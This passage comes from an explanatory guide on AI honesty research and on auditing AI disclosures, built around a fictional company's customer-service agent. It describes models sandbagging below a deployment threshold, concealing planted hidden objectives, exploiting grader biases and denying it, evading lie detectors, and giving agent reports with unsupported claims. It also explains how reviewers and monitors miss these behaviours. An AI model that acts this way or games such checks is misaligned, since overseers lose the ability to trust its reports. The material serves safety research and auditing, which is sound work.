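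Results got worse in one test, on sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). The prompt said that the model would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. After training, the model often admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay below the threshold. Barak and colleagues describe most of these cases as borderline. For Hollin, though, the omitted reason is the important part. A model with the same weakness might admit to closing complaints without replying but not say why.

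It is also unclear whether the training made the model more honest or only more thorough. OpenAI's researchers found no deliberate omissions in the incorrect confessions from before or after training. The tests provoked misconduct in the answer but put little pressure on the model to lie about it afterwards, so there may have been no lying for the training to reduce. More thorough confessions are still useful, because staff can act on a clearly stated failure, but the improvement doesn't show that the method would work on a model that was concealing something.

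The improvement probably doesn't come just from learning to please the judge, because the training judge scored each confession's general accuracy, while the test judge had different instructions and looked for the specific misconduct. Two further experiments would help settle what changed. One would start with a model that lies in its confessions, and the other would request the confession as an ordinary follow-up question to find out whether the separate format matters.

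### Teaching admission with small factual errors

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tried self-report fine-tuning, a method that takes far fewer resources. They wrote 385 school-level questions and paired each with a correct answer and, separately, a false one, for a total of 770 examples. In each example, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant replies honestly. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on both the initial answers and the honest replies, so it learned to make occasional factual mistakes and then admit them.

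They tested it on a very different kind of task, lasting 20 to 150 turns. In one, the user wanted an agent to book flights for a group of visitors, while its system prompt told it to book only American Airlines, although the fares were much higher. In another, the agent had to plan a day trip while secretly sharing the user's location with an outside email address. The prompt told the agent to keep the hidden objective confidential. Afterwards, the researchers asked the agent whether it had a hidden objective, and asked agents without one the same question.

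They measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of admissions that are true) and recall (the share of hidden objectives that the agent admits):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 20 agents have a hidden objective and 20 don't. If 19 of the first group and none of the second say they have one, precision is 1, recall is 0.95 and F1 is about 0.97. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 always denied its hidden objective and had an F1 of 0. After fine-tuning, its F1 averaged 0.98, with false admissions in at most 1% of cases.

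Questioning also recovered 28% to 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task, compared with none from the ordinary model. In a harder test, the researchers gave the agent an innocent cover story to use if it let slip that it had a second objective. The share of true details stayed the same in three of the four tasks.

The training worked only if the model was trained to give the false answers as well as to admit them. When the researchers supplied the false answers as text and trained the model only to admit them, questioning recovered no details of the hidden objectives in any task. A model learns little honesty from practising admissions it would have made anyway. Training it only to give false answers had reduced the accuracy of its admissions from 99% to 72%, which left some dishonesty for the training on admissions to correct.

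Training also worked better when the admissions matched the model's beliefs than when they matched the facts. Using difficult questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong, Li and colleagues trained one version to give admissions that matched the correct answers and another to give admissions that matched its mistaken beliefs. The first version lost most of the benefit, while the second kept much of it. A developer who labels examples using an answer key may therefore train the model to contradict its beliefs rather than to be honest.

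The fine-tuning also reduced how often GPT-4.1 followed the system prompt when it conflicted with the user's instructions, from 72% to 61%. The model may therefore disclose more partly because it ignores the instruction to keep a secret, though the researchers doubt that this is the main cause. Hollin would want to know whether the model had also become worse at following instructions that protect customers' data.

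The hidden objectives also came from the prompt, where the model could read them. A model may be less able to describe an aim it acquired in training. The fine-tuned model disclosed what it had been told to do, whether or not it had done it, so Hollin would still need the action log to establish what happened.

### A reviewer that switches on after the answer

Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, avoid changing the model that does the work. They put the training into an adapter, a small set of extra numbers that software can switch on or off. Each layer of a language model multiplies its input *x* by a large table of numbers, *W*. The adapter adds a correction made from two much smaller tables, *A* and *B*:

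output = Wx + BAx

Training changes only *A* and *B*. For example, using single numbers, if *W* is 3, *BA* is 0.2 and *x* is 10, the output is 30 with the adapter off and 32 with it on. However long the developer trains the adapter, the output with it off stays at 30. Confession training and self-report fine-tuning, by contrast, change the same numbers that produce the model's ordinary answers.

The main model first answers with the adapter off. The software then switches the adapter on and adds an instruction to review the answer. The adapted model, which the researchers call the honest persona, writes a review that ends in "pass" or "fail". The software removes the review before the conversation continues, so the main model never reads it. Because this guarantees that the customer-service agent is unchanged, a developer can make the reviewer as suspicious as they like without making the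 agent more cautious. The design does not guarantee that the review is honest.

The main test used a Llama model that researchers had trained to exploit invented biases in how graders score answers, and to deny doing so. For example, it would insert a country's population in parentheses because its grader supposedly liked that. An outsider cannot tell that such a detail is an attempt to win points.

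| Reviewer | Exploiting answers flagged | Clean answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| The same model without the adapter | 0% | 100% |
| An ordinary Llama model reading the answers | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The same model with the best adapter | 96.6% | 95.3% |

The gap between the second and third rows suggests that the adapter brought out knowledge that wasn't visible in the text. The written reviews support this, because many named the invented bias the model had exploited. Dietz and colleagues accept that the reviewer probably also relies on some superficial clues.

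Half of the answers in the test were exploiting ones, a far higher share than Hollin should expect. Suppose 100 of its 10,000 weekly conversations involve misconduct. At the rates in the table, the reviewer would flag about 97 of them and about 465 of the 9,900 clean ones, so only 17% of its flags would be right. Hollin might accept that for a two-week test, but reading 562 flagged conversations every week would take a lot of staff time.

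The reviewer was poor at spotting made-up statistics unless its training had covered them, perhaps because a model can invent a number without representing it as false. An automated attacker that targeted the reviewer directly needed four attempts on average to get it to pass a harmful answer. Adding the sentence "I note I am being jailbroken" to the review instruction stopped 50 attempts on one model but made no difference on another.

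### Distilling a secretive model into one that admits more

Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, used it to learn about a teacher that wouldn't answer honestly. They took 14 versions of a Llama model, each with a hidden habit, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and with training to deny it. Each one answered ordinary chat requests, and the researchers trained the original Llama model on the answers. They then questioned teachers and students with three different system prompts:

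| System prompt | Teachers that admitted the habit | Students that admitted it |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 4% | 16% |
| Encourages honesty | 7% | 40% |
| Asks directly | 22% | 65% |

These are average shares of answers, and each student's figure comes from the point in its training when it confessed most. The likely explanation is that students learned about the habit faster than they learned to conceal it. For some habits, admissions rose and then fell as training went on, which fits this explanation. Filtering out training answers that openly displayed the habit made no significant difference, so the knowledge passed mainly through subtler patterns in the text.

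A control experiment that repeated the process with a teacher that had no hidden habit shows why such admissions need a baseline. With the direct prompt, the student appeared to admit to 12 of the 14 habits at most 1.5% of the time, but to the other two, building emotional bonds with users and promoting its developer, 16.5% of the time. When pressed to name a goal, it often made up a plausible one about keeping users engaged or promoting the fictional company in its prompt. It did this before distillation too, in 9% and 6.5% of answers.

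Students whose teachers really had these two habits admitted them 100% and 97% of the time, so the true cases still stood out. But a developer who saw a 15% admission rate for one of the habits, with no control to compare it with, might delay a release because of a goal the model didn't have.

The method also has narrow requirements for the student and for how the teachers were trained. A much smaller student admitted the habits only 18% of the time with the direct prompt, less often than the teachers did. When the teachers were trained to keep secrets in a different way, their students admitted the habits just 7% of the time, possibly because those teachers no longer had access to what they were hiding. Prasanna and colleagues therefore suggest that the student be an earlier version of the teacher, which normally only the developer has.

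### Anthropic's comparison of honesty methods

Anthropic compared several techniques in five settings where models state things they believe to be false. In three of the settings, researchers had trained the models to lie. *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models* reports that general fine-tuning for honesty raised the share of honest answers from 27% to 65%, while training on self-reports alone raised it to 52%.

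Anthropic's results were less favourable to reserving a separate part of the reply for honest output. Its researchers marked part of the model's reply as honest-only and tried to make the model treat that part differently, for example by giving it a distinctive style. None of these attempts worked better than making the assistant more honest in general and then asking it for an honest reply. The honest-only part repeated the lies the assistant had learned to tell. These results don't refute confessions, since OpenAI used a stronger model and reinforcement learning, but they do mean that a separate format and reward don't guarantee more honest output.

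Models trained to lie could still often recognise their own lies when asked in a separate conversation, scoring 0.82 to 0.88, where 0.5 is guessing. But Anthropic later found that models fine-tuned to detect lies barely beat ordinary prompted models on unfamiliar kinds of lie. Anthropic also warned that a lie detector scores only assertions, so it misses omissions.

Developers should also check whether any improvement came from the honest content of the training. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* compares the effects of training mid-sized models on their own plausible but false reasoning with those of training on true material. The effects were usually almost identical. If a model's honesty scores rise just as much after training on matched false examples, something other than the honest content caused the rise, such as the format of the answers.

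### Is honesty the easiest way to score well?

The case for confessions depends on honesty being the easiest way to earn the reward. Barak and colleagues give the example of a difficult programming task on which a real solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so training favours the trick. But a model that has used a trick can easily show how it worked, and a judge can check one admitted fault more easily than search for every possible one. Even if a lie would fool the judge half the time, an honest confession earns more reward on average as long as the judge accepts true confessions more than half the time.

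A toy example with invented numbers shows when this argument holds. The confession earns 1 point if the judge accepts it and 0 if not. The judge accepts true confessions 95% of the time, so honesty earns 0.95 on average. It catches false denials 30% of the time, so lying earns 0.70, and training favours honesty. But if the model can predict which faults the judge will miss, it can deny only those. If the judge catches 2% of these denials, lying earns 0.98, and training favours lying about the faults that are hardest to find.

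If the judge accepts true confessions with probability *c* and catches false denials with probability *d*, honesty earns the model more reward on average than lying when *c* is greater than 1 − *d*. With *c* at 0.95, the judge has to catch more than 5% of false denials. Here *d* is the rate for the denials the model would choose to make, not the average over all possible denials.

Critics of OpenAI's argument expect more capable models to end up in the second case. They point out that when a model reports no problems, checking that report is as hard as checking the work itself. Training also rewards a model for reporting whatever the judge will accept, which scores the same as telling the truth when the judge is right and better when the judge is wrong. More training wouldn't average these errors out, because a judge tends to repeat its mistakes. A model could also report several trivial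 faults and leave out the serious one, especially if it is so complicated that the judge might not believe the explanation.

OpenAI's researchers answer that models can't predict a judge perfectly. They are also exploring ways to give the judge more computing time than the model had, and to penalise concealment heavily. Suppose a denial in the toy model loses *p* points if the judge catches it. If the chance of being caught is 2%, a denial scores 0.98 − 0.02*p* on average, so honesty scores higher once *p* is above 1.5. If the chance is 0.1%, *p* must be above 49.

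A penalty that large could give innocent models a reason to confess to faults they didn't commit. If the judge wrongly rejects one honest denial in 100, a model that did nothing wrong would earn only about 0.50 on average by saying so. It would earn more by inventing a fault if the judge was likely to accept more than half of such false confessions. Improving detection is safer. If a more careful examination of a random 10% of sessions caught half of the false denials in them, the overall detection rate would rise from 2% to 6.8%, and honesty would again earn more than false denial without any penalty.

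Experiments with lie detectors suggest that the critics' concern is realistic. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, used a detector to help label the answers on which they trained a model. According to *Avoiding AI Deception*, a summary of the study, one detector caught about 68% of lies. When training allowed the model to move far from its original behaviour, up to 95% of its answers were deceptive, and the detector missed almost all of the lies. When training kept the model close to its original behaviour, the rate fell to as little as 25%. The study tested ordinary answers rather than confessions, but it shows that training with a detector that catches most lies can still teach a model to evade it.

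Neither side has tested the most important case, in which a capable model conceals a serious fault that its judge can't verify. OpenAI's results give developers good reason to use confessions for faults that are easy to check once the model names them, but much less reason to believe a model when it reports having no hidden aims.

### Choices for a developer

None of these studies describes a released model trained by its method. OpenAI presented confessions as a proof of concept, and its researchers have said they want to study them further before deploying them. So Hollin shouldn't assume that a model it rents has had any training of this kind.

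| Method | Effect on the model that does the work | What the developer needs | Main weakness so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confessions | Changes it | A judge that scores only honesty | Models admit what they did more readily than why |
| Self-report fine-tuning | Changes it | A few hundred errors that the model itself makes and then admits | Weaker obedience to the system prompt |
| Split Personality Training | None while the adapter is off | The model's parameters and varied examples of misconduct | Many false alarms when misconduct is rare |
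| Distillation for admissions | None, because a separate student answers | An earlier version of the same model | Invented goals, and little gain with an unrelated student |

A developer that wants a check before release can use the last two methods without changing the product. Confessions will probably suit a developer that wants a disclosure after every task, since the model that did the task can write them itself. Developers can also train agents to flag their own misconduct as they work, so staff can step in before the task is finished.

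Whichever method it uses, the developer has to decide what to do with the model's admissions. Using them to repair tests and graders preserves the model's incentive to confess, but using them to mark down its work weakens that incentive. The developer should reward the model for naming its most serious fault rather than for listing many, or the model will produce long confessions of trivial faults. The developer also has to decide who may request a confession. If a customer could trigger one by typing something that resembled the official request, the model might reveal information it was supposed to withhold. The model should therefore produce these confessions only when the developer's or operator's software requests them.

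### Signs that a model has learned only the form

A model can learn what confessions look like without learning to disclose its faults. Suppose a developer tests two models on 100 sessions in which it knows the agent did something seriously wrong and 100 in which it knows the agent did nothing wrong. One model admits the serious fault in 90 of the first group and confesses to something in 3 of the second. The other lists two minor shortcomings in all 200 sessions and mentions the serious fault in 10. A judge that checks only whether the model confessed to anything would give the second model a perfect score on the first group. Comparing the two groups would give the developer a warning, because the second model's confessions look the same in both.

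Bland wording can also weaken a disclosure. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, many agents partly disclosed their cheating by mentioning a "calibration expectation" or a "compatibility value". They used these phrases to identify the special case in the code but didn't admit that it broke the specification. A developer should check whether a reader who hasn't seen the log could tell from the confession which rule the agent broke and what it did.

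The developer should also be suspicious if a model confesses to a fault in the trained format but denies it in ordinary conversation, because it may have learned to confess only when prompted that way. Software can also miss an honest description of a fault if it reads only a review's final mark. Dietz and colleagues found cases where the reviewer accurately described how the model had exploited a bias, but argued that this was legitimate and passed the answer.

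## Auditing whether disclosures are true and complete

Counting disclosures is as misleading for companies as it is for models that confess after every session. A company can truthfully say it labelled 600 AI-made pictures last year, whether it published 600 or 6,000. An auditor needs the non-disclosure rate, which is the share of cases calling for disclosure in which there was none. To calculate it, the auditor has to find the undisclosed cases another way, because a count of disclosures leaves them out.

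*The AI Disclosure Paradox* (2026), a study of what companies write about AI in their US securities filings, cautions that a filing with no passage about AI isn't evidence that the company doesn't use it. The passages that do exist are hard to classify. Its software classed 3,049 of 26,279 AI-related passages as operational disclosures, but a human check put the number at about 4,345, because the software had missed roughly 1,886 such passages and wrongly included 590.

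### The audit procedure

Suppose Hollin wants to know how often its agent's final reports leave out a change that failed. The audit has six steps:

1. Define which cases call for disclosure. Here, that means every change the database refused.
2. Find out what happened from a source that the discloser doesn't write, such as the database's own log.
3. Draw a random sample of those cases after the agent has written its reports.
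4. Score each case by a rule fixed in advance, such as whether the report names the account and says that the change failed.
5. Correct the result for the scorer's own errors.
6. Report the rate with an interval that shows how far chance could have moved it.

Staff who start from the reports that mention a failure will miss the reports that should have mentioned one but didn't, so they have to take the list of cases from the database.

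A test's answer options and instructions can also create or remove failures. In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, Bronder (2026) had a model play a text adventure in which only the game's software had a record of whether the quest was complete. When the model could end a game only by declaring the quest complete or unreachable, it made one of those claims in 38 of 40 games. After Bronder added "incomplete" as a third answer, the model made either claim in 7 of 40. In another comparison, adding one sentence that explained how to win reduced false verdicts from 18 in 59 games to none in 58, partly because far fewer games reached a verdict. The player model was the same throughout. As with the wording effects in *RealityTest*, an auditor who tries only one version of a test may be measuring the effects of the test's design rather than the model's honesty.

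Bronder also found that repeated runs of the same game often ended differently, so Hollin should run each test case several times. Staff should read some raw transcripts too, because in one game the model wrote "But I do not halt yet" and the software recorded a decision to halt.

### How many cases to check

If staff check 300 refused changes and find that the agent reported every one, the non-disclosure rate may still be above zero. At a true rate of 1%, the chance that all 300 would be reported is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and at higher rates it is smaller. Hollin can therefore put the 95% upper bound on the non-disclosure rate near 1%. If all *n* cases checked were reported, the bound is about 3/*n*, so 30 reported cases are compatible with a rate of almost 10%.

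A single failure among the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%. To bring it back to 1%, staff would need about 475 cases in total with no second failure. They should set the sample size beforehand, because an auditor who keeps adding cases until the result looks good is more likely to pass someone who should fail.

The database in the earlier example rejected about 30 changes a week, so Hollin would need about ten weeks to collect 300 rejections. Hollin could collect them faster by locking 300 records in a copy of the database and asking the agent to change them, though the agent may behave differently if it can tell that the records are a test.

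### Sources of ground truth

| Source | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Planted cases | Whether the agent reports a problem that staff arranged | The model may recognise the test |
| Independent logs | Whether an action took place | They don't record reasons |
| Text detectors | Roughly how much unlabelled text is AI-written | They miss text that imitates a human author |
| Models with a known hidden trait | Whether an auditor's methods can find such a trait | A planted trait may be easier to find than one that arose by accident |
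| Models with censored knowledge | Whether a method brings out facts that training suppressed | They test facts, not aims |
| Readings of internal activity | Clues that a model's answer contradicts what it represents as true | They work poorly on lies learned in training |

Hollin should use logs and planted cases to check claims about its agent's actions. Text detectors become useful when someone else wrote the text. The last three sources matter mainly for claims about aims, which logs cannot settle.

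### Text detectors and their errors

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that nobody can enforce a duty to disclose AI use unless someone can verify the disclosure, and that there is no reliable way to recognise AI-written text afterwards. It cites a finding that widely used detectors misclassified more than half of a set of essays by non-native English writers as AI-generated.

The best detectors are now much more accurate. In 2026 Epoch AI tested three commercial products on passages of about 500 words. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human passages as AI-written, and Originality.ai flagged 4%. All three caught at least 99% of the AI passages written from a simple prompt. But when a model first read five passages by an author and imitated the style, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of its passages, and 24% to 29% in scientific writing.

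By the rule above, no false alarms in 495 passages puts the upper bound on the false alarm rate at 0.6%. But the passages came from only 99 authors, five from each. If a detector tends to misjudge everything a particular person writes, the sample is closer to 99 independent cases, and the bound to 3%. The writers in Epoch AI's sample were also established, so the results don't show how often these detectors wrongly flag people writing in a second language.

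An auditor can reduce false accusations by raising the score at which a detector flags a text, but the detector will then miss more AI text. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, propose setting a cap on false accusations first, then comparing how much AI text each detector still catches. Of the four detectors they tested, only Pangram could meet a cap of 0.5% without losing much of its ability to catch AI text. An open-source detector flagged 31% to 78% of human passages, depending on the genre, even at its best threshold. Detectors therefore vary too much for a general verdict on whether they work.

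Even a good detector isn't reliable enough to settle whether a particular text was written with AI. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing placed its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites the case as a warning against treating a detector's flag as proof of who wrote a text. Estimating how common AI use is across many texts is easier, because an auditor can correct for the detector's average error without knowing which flags are wrong.

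Take 1,000 unlabelled articles and a detector that catches 80% of AI-written text (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 2% of human text. It flags 120 articles, or 12%. If *x* of the articles are AI-written, the expected number of flags is 0.8*x* + 0.02(1,000 − *x*). Setting this equal to 120 gives *x* = 128, so about 12.8% are AI-written. Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction:

true share = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

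With 1,000 articles, sampling error alone gives an interval of roughly 10% to 15% for the AI-written share, assuming the two error rates are right. If the AI-written articles imitate human authors and the detector catches only 60% of them, the same 120 flags imply that 17% of the articles are AI-written. The auditor should measure the detector's error rates on text similar to what is being audited.

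Visokay and colleagues corrected for detector errors when estimating how much of the whole web contains AI text. They measured false alarms on pages archived before 2022, when almost no text was AI-written, and estimated sensitivity separately for English and other languages. Their main detector caught 72% of AI-written text in an English benchmark but only 36% in a multilingual one. They estimated that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The interval, 22.9% to 24.4%, includes uncertainty about the detectors.

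### Estimating the cases that nobody found

A regulator might want to know what share of water companies' AI-written notices carry a label. It finds 600 labelled notices. An independent detector, run on all notices, finds 500 AI-written ones, 300 of which are labelled.

The detector found 300 of the 600 labelled notices, or half. If it also found half of the unlabelled ones, there are 400 of those, since it found 200. The total is then 1,000 (600 × 500 / 300), and the disclosure rate is 60%. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by catching and marking some animals, then counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

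Chance could move this disclosure rate by about three percentage points either way. A much larger error arises if the detector isn't equally good at finding labelled and unlabelled notices:

| Share of unlabelled notices the detector finds | Unlabelled notices | Total | True disclosure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, the same as for labelled ones | 400 | 1,000 | 60% |
| 25% | 800 | 1,400 | 43% |
| 80% | 250 | 850 | 71% |

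The regulator would see the same three counts in every row and calculate 60% from them. The second row is the most worrying, because a company that hides its use of AI may also edit the text to make it harder to detect. The third row could occur if careful companies both label their notices and rewrite them thoroughly. The estimate would be worst if the detector looked for the same hidden mark that prompts the label, since it would find almost nothing among unlabeled notices.

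The method also assumes that every notice the detector finds is AI-written. If people wrote 50 of the 200 unlabelled ones, the estimated total falls to 900 and the disclosure rate rises to 67%.

Using a second detector helps only if it makes different mistakes. Visokay and colleagues found that Pangram's commercial detector missed 36% of the AI texts that the company's open model had missed, but only 4% of those the open model had caught. They left the commercial product out of their estimate because including both would have counted much of the same evidence twice.

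### Models whose secrets the auditor knows

Auditors can't check a model's answer about its aims against a log, so they test their methods on models whose hidden traits they know. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of a Llama model, each with one of 14 traits, such as flattering every user or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They trained the models not to admit these traits. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its trait, and the attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

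With an ordinary chat interface, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The most useful extra tool raised this to 58.0%. In this tool, a second model wrote many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text, outside the chat format. The models hardest to audit had learned their trait from example conversations and were then trained with a direct penalty for admitting it. On these models, success averaged 22.2% across the tools, and no tool beat the chat interface by more than about two percentage points.

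A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a model has no hidden trait. If Hollin thought there was a 20% chance of a hidden trait, a fruitless search at the 35.5% success rate would lower that estimate only to 14%, even if the search never reported a trait that wasn't there. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much weaker than current models, so a search today might do better. But Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that traits planted by narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than ones that emerge during ordinary training.

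Censored models let auditors test methods of eliciting hidden knowledge without first training a model to hide it. Chinese developers train their models to refuse or give false answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, but the models occasionally answer correctly, so they have the knowledge. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, asked two Qwen models 90 questions and compared the answers with more than 1,500 facts. Over ten answers to each question, the smaller model normally revealed 26% of the facts, but it revealed 73% after fine-tuning for honesty on unrelated subjects. None of the methods tested eliminated false answers.

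The most practical result is that when the researchers showed a model its own answer as if another model had written it, the model judged its accuracy almost as well as an uncensored model did. Asking the model directly whether its last answer had been inaccurate worked less well. Under direct questioning, the larger model raised more false alarms, and the smaller one confessed more often after truthful answers than after false ones. This supports showing Hollin's model a transcript of its own session labelled as another model's, though a model may judge facts about history better than it judges its own conduct.

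### Lie detectors

Another approach is to look for signs of lying in the model's internal activity. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, tested four detectors. Two were probes that read the model's activations. A third used the probabilities of the model's yes-or-no answers to unrelated questions, and the fourth was an AI judge that read the model's written reasoning and its answer.

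Cooney and colleagues first instructed 31 models, from 2 billion to a trillion parameters, to lie about facts they knew. All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models. The researchers then trained 13 models to lie about a hidden trait. They scored detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.50:

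| Detector | Lies the model was told to tell | Lies learned in training |
|---|---|---|
| The three that don't read the reasoning | 0.81 to 0.85 | 0.50 to 0.65 |
| AI judge that reads the reasoning | Above 0.9 for most models | 0.82 |

The judge's score of 0.82 overstates its ability to detect lies. To be sure that the trained models were lying and not mistaken, the researchers kept only cases in which the reasoning text stated the truth, and the judge reads that same text. This excluded any lie that left no trace of the truth in the model's reasoning. Any test of a lie detector has a similar problem, because the testers must first show that the model believes something other than what it said, so they can include only lies that some method already exposes.

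Published accuracy figures also need checking. When Cooney and colleagues repeated an earlier study of one of the probes, they found a discrepancy in how the study's code set the threshold. After they corrected it, the share of lies the probe caught fell from 96% to 73%. They conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, though they may be useful alongside other tools. Hollin could look more closely when a detector raises a flag, but it shouldn't count the absence of a flag as a pass.

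### How false confessions spoil a count

Cooney and colleagues also asked ordinary models, with no planted traits, about four of the AuditBench traits, using 40 questions for each. Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed in 17.5% to 20% of its answers, depending on the trait, while two Qwen models did so in 0% to 2.5%. The main AuditBench models are versions of the same Llama model, so an admission from one of them is weak evidence until an auditor has asked the original model the same question. The AuditBench tool that altered a model's activations to make it more honest also led models to confess falsely to misconduct. The investigator pursued these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

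Consider an audit of 1,000 sessions, 50 of which contain a real breach, with a model that admits 60% of real breaches:

| False confessions in clean sessions | True admissions | False admissions | Total | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30 | 190 | 220 | 14% |
| 2% | 30 | 19 | 49 | 61% |

An auditor who counts admissions would put the breach rate in the first row at 22%, when it is 5%. In the second row, the count of 49 is close to the true total of 50 only because 19 false admissions nearly offset the 20 breaches that the model didn't admit. If a developer got the first model to admit 90% of real breaches, the total number of admissions would rise only from 220 to 235.

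If the auditor knows both error rates, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives 5% in both rows. But the interval runs from 0% to about 11% for the first model and from about 3% to 7% for the second, and the first is too wide to be much use. The auditor should therefore include sessions known to be clean, to measure the rate of false confessions, and check each admission against the log before counting it.

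### AI judges that pass too much

Auditors often use an AI model to score cases because people can't read them all. The study of real coding sessions by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich shows why they should check the judge first. A person re-examined 99 claims from agents' final reports without seeing the AI judge's verdicts:

| | Judge: supported | Judge: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Person: supported | 29 | 7 |
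| Person: unsupported | 37 | 26 |

The judge accepted 67% of the claims and the person accepted 36%. In 37 of their 44 disagreements, the judge was more favourable to the agent. In one session the agent reported creating a numbered pull request, but the log showed only that it had inspected an automated test run and read some files. Because the judge's errors mostly favoured the agent and so didn't cancel out, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich treat its overall estimate that 35.3% of claims were unsupported as a minimum.

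The person's scoring also had to be redone. When "partly supported" was an option, 77% of the verdicts were "partly supported", which made the comparison almost useless. A yes-or-no rule solved this. Bronder found that removing a middle option can distort a model's answers, but the auditor can require a yes or no from the scorer and still let the model say it isn't sure.

An AI judge can also describe a fault in its notes without failing the output. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared an AI judge with human reviewers on an ordering agent for food and drink companies. In one batch the judge's pass-or-fail check caught 2 of the 9 recurring problems that people found, and in another it caught none of 23 defects, although the judge's written notes often described the faults. The judge had scores only for intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of 114 notes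 about order confirmations or shopping carts under brand voice, and the pass-or-fail check did not use any of those scores.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the Rogan–Gladen correction fails when a judge flags nothing, because there may have been no defects or the judge may be unable to catch them. Hollin should give a new judge some sessions with known defects and trace one flag through to the person who is supposed to act on it.

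Human checks must also cover cases that the judge passed. Feng and colleagues used software to find admissions of failure in models' answers, and had a person check examples from seven groups, including answers the software had marked as containing no admission. The person and the software agreed on 80 of 97 examples, and the software never marked an admission where the person found none. Its disclosure rates are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

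Diep warns that a sample chosen partly by the judge's verdicts doesn't directly give the judge's error rates. For example, suppose a judge passes 900 reports and fails 100. Staff re-check 50 from each group and find 5 false reports among those it passed and 40 among those it failed. Applied to the full groups, these rates imply 90 false reports among the 900 passed and 80 among the 100 failed, so the judge caught 80 of 170, or 47%. Using the sample counts without scaling them up would give 40 of 45, or 89%.

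### Spending a fixed number of audits

Hollin's staff can check 100 of the week's 2,000 changes. The 2,000 include 100 high-stakes changes, such as refunds and disconnections, where a false report costs €500 on average. The other 1,900 are mostly changes to payment dates, where a false report costs €5. Assume that 2% of reports are false in each group.

A random sample of 100 changes would include about five high-stakes ones, and staff checking it would uncover false reports worth €59.50 on average (5 × 2% × €500, plus 95 × 2% × €5). If staff instead checked 84 high-stakes changes and 16 others, they would uncover about €842 worth, 14 times as much.

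To get the 84 and 16, multiply each group's size by the cost of a false report, which gives 50,000 and 9,500, then divide the audits in that proportion. When the groups have similar failure rates, this split also gives the most precise estimate of the total cost. Checking all 100 high-stakes changes would uncover more, about €1,000, but Hollin would learn nothing about the other 1,900, where problems could grow unnoticed.

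An auditor who samples some groups of reports more heavily than others has to weight the results before quoting an overall rate. If 5% of high-stakes reports and 1% of the others are false, about 4.4% of the sampled reports will be false, compared with 1.2% of the reports on all 2,000 changes. Visokay and colleagues, for example, examined all of the roughly 900 most widely linked domains and a small fraction of the rest, then weighted the results by the number of pages in each group.

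### Who should audit, and with what access

The access an auditor needs depends on the disclosure. Anyone can open a chat window to look for a banner, and Indicator needed only ordinary accounts to test platforms' labels. These audits work best when outsiders do them unannounced, because the company can't prepare.

To audit final reports, an outsider needs the harness's log, a second record such as the database's, and a complete list of the agent's jobs. The auditor, not Hollin, should choose the sample. Hollin's staff can do the weekly checks, but if the result is meant to convince a regulator, someone who loses nothing from a bad result should repeat some of them.

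Checking claims about a model's aims requires the developer's cooperation. In AuditBench, the most effective tools let the investigator write the beginning of the model's reply or have it continue plain text, which a customer can't do in a chat window. Access to the model's internal activity helped less overall but made a difference in some cases. For one group of models that opposed AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in 8 of 16 runs when it could see which concepts were active inside the model, and in 1 of 16 when it couldn't. An auditor should ask for both kinds of access, and for an earlier version of the model to use as a control. Hollin can't grant any of this for a model it rents, so it should ask the developer for the results of an independent audit, including the share of known hidden traits that the auditor's methods could find.

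Auditors make mistakes too. In Bronder's study, separate AI reviewers twice refuted claims by the lead analyst before the results were final. The reviewers came from a single model family, so Bronder also had another developer's model repeat two of the main analyses. When two people and three AI scorers applied the same written rules to 28 cases, each confirmed between 15 and 26, and all five agreed on only nine. At least two people should therefore score some of the same cases, and the audit should publish how often they disagreed. Detection tools also need regular checks. Jabarian and Imas want routine, published audits of text detectors, like bank stress tests, because detectors and the tools for evading them keep changing.

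### After a failed audit

Hollin should decide what counts as a failure before it sees the result. If it can tolerate a non-disclosure rate of 1%, the audit should pass only when the upper bound is 1% or lower. One clean week of 30 refused changes is too little evidence to pass or fail the audit, so Hollin should keep its other safeguards until it has more.

When an audit fails, staff should first correct the affected customers' records, checking every change of the affected kind since the last audit that passed. In the meantime, Hollin should stop relying on the disclosure that failed. For example, the harness can produce the list of refused changes, and a person can approve refunds before the agent pays them.

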